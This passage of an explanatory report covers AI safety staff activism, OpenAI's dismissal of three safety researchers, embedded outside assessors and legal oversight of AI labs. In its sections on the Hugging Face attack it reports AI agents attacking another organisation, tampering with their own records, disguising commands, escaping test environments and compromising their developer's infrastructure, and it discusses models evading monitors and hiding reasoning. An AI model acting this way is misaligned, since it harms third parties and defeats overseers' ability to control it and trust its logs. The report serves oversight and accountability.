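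Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is looking to amend these clauses, including in existing contracts, because of Liguori's campaign. No other outlet has confirmed this. If it is true, her resignation led DeepMind to reconsider terms that affect every researcher with the same contract, although it did not change the military deals she was protesting. DeepMind would give up very little by removing the clause, and keeping it had become embarrassing.

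Before she quit, Liguori helped organise a demonstration outside DeepMind's office in February, and after the Pentagon deal she used sick leave and holiday to stop working for a while. According to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, she concluded that petitions were not enough and that the staff should have gone on strike.

Turner resigned in June, and Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, left in October. Dean left in August to start a company with three colleagues, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Turner updated his essay to credit Dean with honouring his 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information showed Dean had left because of the Pentagon deal.

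### Pacing the Frontier

Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees privately warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter by members of Congress, who cited the New York Times, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The lawmakers noted that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter.

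Employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* in July, the same month as the attack. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI employee who had coined the term "pacing", described it as a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. The Wall Street Journal described it as a call for an international effort to slow development so that safety research could catch up.

Wang said that 1,386 people had signed, including her. Of these, 394 (about 28%) worked at OpenAI. She guessed that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of all employees at frontier developers, which would imply a total workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. Her rough guess suggests that at least nine in ten employees did not sign. Some may have disagreed, and others may have been too busy or afraid to sign.

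In late August METR published its report on the attack. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, found it alarming and resigned publicly days later. He warned that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. His warning spread widely and drew lawmakers' attention. Amodei and Altman then endorsed the idea of pacing, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

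Coxon's resignation may have achieved more than Jan Leike's in 2024, which embarrassed OpenAI but did not get his team its computing power. Coxon left when a major incident was already in the news, and a petition with more than a thousand signatures supported him. His demand was also easier for a chief executive to accept, because an executive who agrees that everyone should slow down gives up nothing until the others agree too. Leike's team had wanted computers that OpenAI was using for other work.

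The companies have acted since then, but largely at their own discretion. On 12 September Altman followed Anthropic in promising outside evaluators much more access. Anthropic delayed its next model's training in November, and OpenAI proposed common limits for the industry at the end of that month. These measures do not bind all the developers to a common pace, which is what the petitioners had asked for, and each company can still restart or speed up its training when it chooses.

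### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around the beginning of October 2026. All three had helped write a 2025 paper, with Korbak and Balesni as lead authors, that argued developers should preserve the chance to monitor a model's chain of thought.

Over the summer, employees of several AI companies discussed designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, proposed in a draft that companies avoid them. Balesni shared the draft in an OpenAI channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. Balesni discussed it with a director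 and a senior executive. He also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, and says that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He worried that METR would get too little access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the records, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on the messaging app Signal.

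On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak within weeks. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

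### The disputed reasons

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings about the loss of monitorability, according to his post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni, who called the dismissals "pretextual", says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking.

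Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. She later opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Greenblatt denies having leaked any to The Information.

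OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. In a note reproduced by Financial Express, its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," they added. The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). It also said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

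OpenAI did not disclose the specific violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It said it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a normal policy and can protect the employees as well as the company. The policy also means that outsiders cannot check the company's account, because they would need to know what information each researcher allegedly mishandled, which rule applied at the time, and how OpenAI treated other employees who did similar things. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives put some of these questions to Altman on 29 October and asked for answers by 13 November.

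Some of the circumstances fit either account. Before his dismissal, Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had publicly put the chance that AI would kill everyone above 10%. OpenAI had tolerated this blunt criticism from both men, which is some evidence for its denial. But it dismissed them only after they had begun working closely with outsiders on two commercially sensitive subjects, its model designs and the Hugging Face attack. A company could have a real concern about secrets and also be less willing to forgive people who had caused it trouble.

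The blogger Zvi (thezvi) observed that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. He attributed this to OpenAI's history, including its earlier dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. That history gives outsiders a reason for suspicion, but it is not evidence about what these three researchers did.

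### Three recommendations and a chilling effect

On 8 October the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another OpenAI advisory body. Although they had just lost their jobs, their recommendations were modest, and they did not ask to be reinstated. They wanted OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety assessors, to preserve the monitorability of its most advanced models, and to continue supporting open discussion between its researchers and outside safety organisations.

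OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with the recommendations. It said it was finalising contracts with assessors. The terms of those contracts matter more than the promise itself. OpenAI also accepted that the industry, including OpenAI, needed a common commitment on monitorability. The researchers had asked for a stricter commitment that companies would not go ahead with developments that further weaken monitoring while they rely on it for safety. OpenAI's reply contained no such limit on its own designs.

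The third recommendation included a request for written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI replied that many of its researchers already did so productively, but it did not set out any rules. The lack of rules could matter more than OpenAI's stated agreement. Korbak and Balesni say that they followed the norms of the time, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies while they worked on the Hugging Face investigation. If they are right, even a careful employee could not tell which conversations might lead to dismissal. If OpenAI is right that the policies were clear, publishing them would take little effort and would reassure the remaining staff.

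The researchers say that their former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. This is plausible whatever OpenAI's motive was, since employees who hear only rumours will probably assume the worst. But the evidence is second-hand and comes from people in a dispute with the company. Zvi noted that current OpenAI employees had not commented on the dismissals, and their silence could come from fear, legal advice or ordinary discretion. The dismissals did not silence everyone, since unnamed sources still talked to Mills for her November article.

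For safety staff, the case shows a weakness in bargaining through outsiders. An employee who wants an industry-wide limit has to talk to people at other organisations, because no single company can grant it. The more useful those conversations are, the closer they come to information the employer wants to protect. Whistleblower laws may protect some disclosures, but much of this work is ordinary technical discussion that doesn't resemble a report of wrongdoing.

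### Why a concession after a protest may have another cause

When a company changes its rules after a staff protest, the protest may not be the cause. Suppose a company tightens its rules after eight out of every ten serious incidents, whatever its staff do, and the staff write an open letter after every incident. Concessions will then follow eight out of ten letters, even if no executive reads any of them.

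The events of 2026 resemble this example. The Hugging Face attack came before *Pacing the Frontier*, Coxon's resignation, the promises about outside evaluators and most of the training pauses, and could have caused each of them independently. The letter and the resignation may also have made executives act faster or promise more, but the dates alone are not enough to distinguish their effects from the attack's. OpenAI had already dropped its non-disparagement terms when *Right to Warn* appeared, so that letter's publication cannot have caused the change.

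Timing can also hide a protest's influence. An executive may drop a plan because she expects her staff to object, so there is no petition to count. Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google eight years after the Maven protest, too late for anyone to connect the two by comparing dates. Officials told reporters about the connection themselves, and they had no obvious reason to flatter the protesters. Such testimony is better evidence of influence than a short interval between a demand and a concession.

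The table compares what employees asked for with what they got. Durability means how long a concession lasted or, if it is still in force, what it depends on.

| Protest | Main demand | What followed | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Cancel the project and never build warfare technology | Google did not renew the contract and pledged not to build certain weapons | Google removed the pledge in February 2025 |
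| Google staff letters, 2026 | Refuse classified military work | Google signed, with limits that do not bind the Pentagon | No binding concession to preserve |
| DeepMind union drive, 2026 | Recognition, an ethics body and a right to refuse projects | Google declined recognition and agreed to mediated talks | Depends on a ballot and on what the union may negotiate |
| Protests over OpenAI's Pentagon deal, 2026 | Limits on military use | Altman promised to renegotiate parts of the deal | OpenAI would have to enforce any limits against its own customer |
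| *Right to Warn*, 2024 | Freedom to criticise, reporting channels and protection for public disclosure | OpenAI had already dropped most non-disparagement terms; Anthropic later added protections | Mostly company policy, which companies can change |
| Liguori's resignation, 2026 | An end to military work | DeepMind is reportedly looking to amend its lifelong non-disparagement clauses | Unconfirmed |
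| *Pacing the Frontier* and Coxon's resignation, 2026 | A slower pace for the whole industry | Chief executives endorsed the idea and promised evaluators more access | Voluntary, with no common limit |
| Letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 | Embedded assessors, monitorable models and open discussion | OpenAI agreed in general terms | Depends on the assessors' contracts and on rules for staff |

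## Outside assessors: what was promised and what was agreed

OpenAI told its three dismissed researchers that it was finalising contracts with embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company with access to its internal systems. It had already tried a short version of this arrangement. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate on its premises: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from the evaluator METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR.

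### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI planned a two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July, but the investigators' written reports about problems with the data led to two more visits and tripled their time on site. Their first report raised questions about how the company had put its data together, so OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August. Their second report pointed out that the data was incomplete, and the company had them return on 15 and 16 August to work with a fuller set of transcripts.

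METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven specific questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. The questions cover what the agents did and in what order, how they worked together, why they joined the attack, and how they tampered with their own records. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's investigation and planned repairs. The investigators could establish what the agents had done, but not whether OpenAI was responding well. Safety staff bargaining over the repairs would have wanted to know that. The investigators also could not query the internal model most involved in the attack, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too.

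The three had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They couldn't read it all, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Some of the evidence was also false. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised a command it had run, though only on a small scale. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

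OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report contained over 100 excerpts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

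METR also disclosed a pressure that no contract mentions, which was its staff's worry that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. The staff acknowledged that this worry had affected some of their judgement calls, but they stood by their findings. An assessor who depends on future invitations has a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks.

These terms were still better than the ones METR had accepted in June. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, and the company had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. Both sides informally understood that the review was only meant to protect secrets, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

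The June post also shows why evaluators wanted inside access. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported some misbehaviour by its models, partly through extensive monitoring of internal deployment. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI launched the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, which its main monitoring did not cover. An evaluator who sees the incidents a company has detected learns little about what the company doesn't monitor. METR had cautioned that nobody could check from outside whether future models were simply getting better at evading the monitors.

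### What "employee-like access" could mean

On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing independent evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Altman said the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to the NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio).

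The phrase leaves open which employee an assessor should be compared with, and this matters because companies do not show every department the same information. In October METR suggested a more precise standard for experiments on unreleased models. Evaluators would ideally have the access to code and infrastructure, including training code, that an employee studying similar questions typically has, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

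Even that standard would not let an assessor inform anyone outside the company, because an ordinary employee may see a great deal but cannot publish it. Assessors also need the right to publish, which had to come from the contracts.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic was the first to put its pledge into practice. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information would help malicious people or competitors, but evaluators could examine that information and publish their evidence and conclusions. It also set conditions for the evaluators' independence, such as holding no equity in the company they evaluate.

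Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic may redact only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture.

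UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, reports two more terms that matter to safety staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR may also describe publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed, and say whether it considers the removal justified.

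Excluding architecture is commercially reasonable, since a rival could copy a published design. But design can matter a great deal for safety. OpenAI's Astra, for example, became harder to monitor partly because of its design. If Anthropic adopted a similar one, METR could perhaps report that the model's written reasoning had become less informative, but might have to leave out the cause. Safety staff at other companies who wanted to argue against the design would lack the detail they most needed.

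Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers. METR, so far the only one in the top tier, has the best terms. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. A claim that outsiders evaluated a model could therefore refer to very different arrangements.

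METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks after the announcement and examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, a much broader right than the one it had described in October. The company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

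It is not clear why the two sets of terms differ. Anthropic may have agreed on the assessment separately, since METR had already been reviewing its Risk Reports for a year. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert might have reached a different conclusion but cannot see the evidence to check.

Others doubt that six people are enough. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that such a team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and would leave something unreviewed. He had not seen METR's work, but the three investigators at OpenAI had already had the same problem with the records of a single incident.

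### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In a passage quoted by ITPro, OpenAI said that, depending on the work, assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with the responsible engineers.

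**Apollo Research.** The evaluator is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on them. OpenAI has set out four claims for them to test:

- training did not reward subversion
- strong tests do not bring it out
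- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from the team because of security risks, technical infeasibility or intellectual property, and that it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If other employees get in touch, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation with them.

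Apollo cannot publish what an employee says unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, a step the agreement calls attestation. Suppose an engineer mentions that somebody switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records or ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may publish that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against a mistaken remark by one engineer. But a request for attestation reveals to OpenAI what somebody has said, and with a short list of approved contacts, the company might easily guess who said it.

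METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample versions of the model from different points in the run, read records of what the model did, and see what the monitors flagged. It sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed in October. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack. The two have agreed in principle on a broader second assessment, covering OpenAI's monitors, but not yet on its scope.

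**Transluce**, a non-profit, has published the fullest account of its terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff will examine how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. They will have access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, along with the models' raw reasoning, selected evaluations, many transcripts and safety case documents. They can ask for more, and will publish what they asked for and what OpenAI refused.

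OpenAI approves individual Transluce employees and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to redactions, but may not publish results about internal-only models. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-like" access.

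**Goodfire** works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Its researchers will monitor training runs and help fix undesired behaviour. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work. It could still make models safer, and safety staff may welcome the help, but a company that debugs OpenAI's training is poorly placed to judge whether the training was safe. thezvi also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

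| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, incidents, safety practices and risk management | Whether models subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of alignment evaluations | Inner workings of models during training |
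| Duration | From October 2026 | Four months | A first phase limited to one run | Six weeks from early December | Part of OpenAI's first phase |
| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved contacts; OpenAI must know about others | As agreed for the assessment | Approved researchers | Works alongside OpenAI's researchers |
| Publication | No prior approval | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | One report, with nothing on internal-only models | Some lessons; mainly for internal use |
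| Redaction | Customer data, privileged material, some architecture | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| Disputes | METR may publicly contest a redaction | Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work | OpenAI's general procedure | OpenAI contact, then executives and the Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's general procedure |

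### How far OpenAI's terms fall short

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She thought conversations with staff were important because "they help you find your blind spots."

Slack messages also matter because employees wrote them for each other, whereas a company can prepare a document for an assessor. Ilya Sutskever's case against Altman in 2023 rested partly on Slack messages. An assessor who wanted to know whether testers had objected to a launch would probably look in Slack first.

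thezvi raised what may be the most serious objection for safety staff, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo might come across a broken rule while it studies internal use, and METR might find one in the monitoring records. But neither has the job of comparing a release with the *Preparedness Framework*. At Anthropic, METR's remit includes the company's safety practices.

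The three dismissed researchers all regarded the announcement as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Mikita Balesni recalled that in the week he left OpenAI, outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. If he remembers correctly, the promise was weakening within about three weeks, and the people who negotiated the terms did not treat it as binding. Tomek Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Both men are in a dispute with OpenAI. Transluce is not, and it also says it does not have employee-like access.

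OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations, and that the company expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time and share what it learned. The company also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, wrote that assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

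The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with pilots, especially as an assessor with wide access could become a security risk, but it is a weaker reason for the particular limits OpenAI chose. OpenAI could have modeled its terms on those Anthropic had announced a month earlier. The AI Evaluator Forum has also already published a standard, AEF-1, which Transluce plans to use to document its conditions.

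OpenAI's one fairly specific promise of deeper access is a further assessment with Transluce, which the two plan to carry out over about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include more models and information on how evaluation results affect release decisions, but they have not settled the details. thezvi thought the four assessors were good choices and the programme was worth having, since nobody had forced OpenAI to start it. But he noted that the company linked it to the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from September that asks for independent assessment, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. An executive who wanted to refuse more access could say that OpenAI had already done what the accord required.

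### Why the right to describe the limits matters

Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and considers it an essential part of the agreement. If an assessor lacked this right, readers could not tell whether it found nothing wrong, had no chance to look, or found something that the company removed.

Suppose assessors carry out ten assessments and find a serious problem in four. The company redacts the problem from three of those reports and lets the fourth appear in full. If the assessors may not mention redactions, the public sees nine reports that show no serious problem, although three of them had one redacted. If the assessors may say that a redaction changed what readers can conclude, those three reports carry a warning and readers can place more trust in the other six. The company also gains less from redacting a finding, because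 the warning will attract attention.

A warning gives journalists, legislators and the company's own directors a specific question to ask, though it does not prove that there is a problem, since companies also redact harmless secrets. It could also help employees who know what the company removed, because they can raise the matter internally without being the first to reveal that something is missing.

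METR's November report on Anthropic shows how much such a right can achieve and what its limits are. Readers know that Anthropic removed most of the key evidence and roughly what kind it was, but they have to take METR's word for what it meant. That may be reasonable, but it makes METR's independence more important, and METR has said that concern about future invitations influenced some of its choices at OpenAI.

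### What an assessor can do for safety staff

Safety staff often see breaches that nobody else can. An assessor with access to the logs could confirm, for instance, that testers never got the fourteen days they were promised with a finished model. The company would then have more to lose by breaking such a promise.

An assessor can also strengthen an argument that staff are losing. An engineer who says that a monitor has gaps may look like someone who always wants more monitoring. If METR finds the same gaps, executives must deal with a second opinion that may soon be published. Staff can prepare by writing conditions that an assessor can check, and by asking executives to include compliance with them in the assessor's scope.

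OpenAI's rules on contact make this harder. An employee who is not on the approved list and writes to Apollo should expect OpenAI to find out before any real conversation begins. OpenAI may have good security reasons for wanting to know. But after the three dismissals a few weeks earlier, a cautious employee would probably stay silent or wait until an assessor happened to ask the right question.

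The most useful provision for staff at OpenAI may be Transluce's duty to send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's 2025 framework had dropped the monthly reports that directors once received automatically. Transluce's findings will reach them without anyone having to ask, and will cover internal-only models that the public report cannot discuss. Transluce can also complain directly to the committee about access. Because the board can reverse a release, an outsider's evidence will reach people who can act on it. For now, the arrangement covers only one report, on the quality of OpenAI's evaluations.

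The assessors themselves cannot block a release. In May METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, in which the company had argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. Its review appeared about three months after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not need METR's agreement to release the model, and METR had no power to make the company withdraw it.

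OpenAI's assessments will have the same timing problem. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the day after it announced the four agreements. Transluce's six weeks end in January at the earliest, and Apollo's four months in March. Reports published then could influence later models, or embarrass executives who ignored a warning. Safety staff who want a report to affect a particular launch would need a separate release condition that requires the company to wait until the assessor has finished and to answer the findings in writing.

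An assessor that disagrees with a company can publish its objections or leave. If it leaves, it loses its access and the company can continue with other assessors, a drawback Hirschman described. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place permanently in large banks, but those examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change what it does. METR's six employees can publish their objections to a model, but Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether to release it.

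## Laws, regulators and courts as enforcers

Unlike outside assessors, attorneys general and courts can order a company to change what it does if it has broken a legal duty. A promise in an internal policy does not usually create such a duty, but it can if the company makes the same promise to a government in return for something, if a statute obliges the company to keep it, or if the company advertises it and misleads the public. Most of the evidence is about OpenAI, because it has made such a deal, falls under such a statute, and faces a lawsuit over its public assurances.

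### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a charity, which gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California a say in its plans. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charities with assets in the state. OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business, but changed the plan after both attorneys general intervened. Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, which has shareholders and a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26% of it and can appoint its directors, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

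Delaware and California agreed not to object to OpenAI's new plan in return for commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises Delaware's terms, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is the text of OpenAI's agreement with California.

Under the commitment that matters most to safety staff, the board's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also promised California a contract between the nonprofit and the company that would give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published that contract but had to send California a copy.

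On paper this is stop power, because no executive can override the committee. By September 2026 the *Preparedness Framework* still did not mention this power. But the power belongs to directors, and the California agreement gives safety staff no right to bring a dispute to them. The committee also oversees development, but the agreement mentions halting only releases and doesn't specify whether the committee could stop a training run or internal deployment.

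OpenAI accepted several terms to keep the committee independent. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI also had a year to ensure that at least one more director served only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026, with about a month left, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not yet done so. This meant Kolter's colleagues on the committee also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to restrain.

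OpenAI must notify California in advance of any material change to the committee's authority. It must also give 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, or the loss of its power to appoint directors. Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. But OpenAI has no specific duty to report that the committee has halted a release, or that executives have launched a model over staff objections.

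If OpenAI and the state disagree, the San Francisco Superior Court decides. The agreement sets no penalty, so the most likely remedy is an order to comply. Employees are not parties to it and probably could not sue under it. But OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's written consent. That makes it much more durable than the informal delegation Baker, Gibbons and Murphy described, which a boss can always take back.

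### Two delays that became public in court

When the states announced the deal, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed other models by asking for more information before its final review. Nobody had pushed back, according to the testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain.

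Kolter's testimony is the best evidence so far that an OpenAI oversight body has changed release dates, and it became public only because a competitor sued. The quoted testimony doesn't identify the models or the dates, so the delays may have come before the agreements with the states. It is also unclear whether safety staff had asked for the delays. The lack of resistance could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays they could easily accept.

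The committee can act only on what it knows, and its members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone works full-time to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part that "ensures safety". OpenAI's agents had been escaping their test environments for about two months before they attacked Hugging Face, and outsiders don't know whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation of the attack.

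### California's duty to follow your own rules

The deal with the attorneys general binds only OpenAI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers every company that has more than $500 million in yearly revenue and trains models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each company must publish a safety framework and follow it. If it breaks the framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

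The company decides what most of the framework contains. It has to describe how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside evaluators and reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company, but the law sets no minimum for any of these. If the company promises fourteen days of testing, it must provide them, but it can choose to promise only "appropriate" testing, which commits it to very little. It can also amend the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

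Other duties give outsiders more to check. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. If it redacts anything, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. The public cannot see these summaries.

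Before passing the bill, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. An earlier draft described by the California Assembly would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether companies followed their own safety protocols. The final law does not require these audits, so the attorney general depends heavily on what companies publish and what employees report.

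### Who may report, and to whom

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include deaths or injuries caused by a model that has escaped control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A tester who looks for dangerous abilities would almost certainly qualify, but an engineer who builds the product might not. California's general whistleblower law can protect employees who are not covered but report a breach of SB 53. METR's staff at Anthropic are not Anthropic employees, so the special protection would not cover them.

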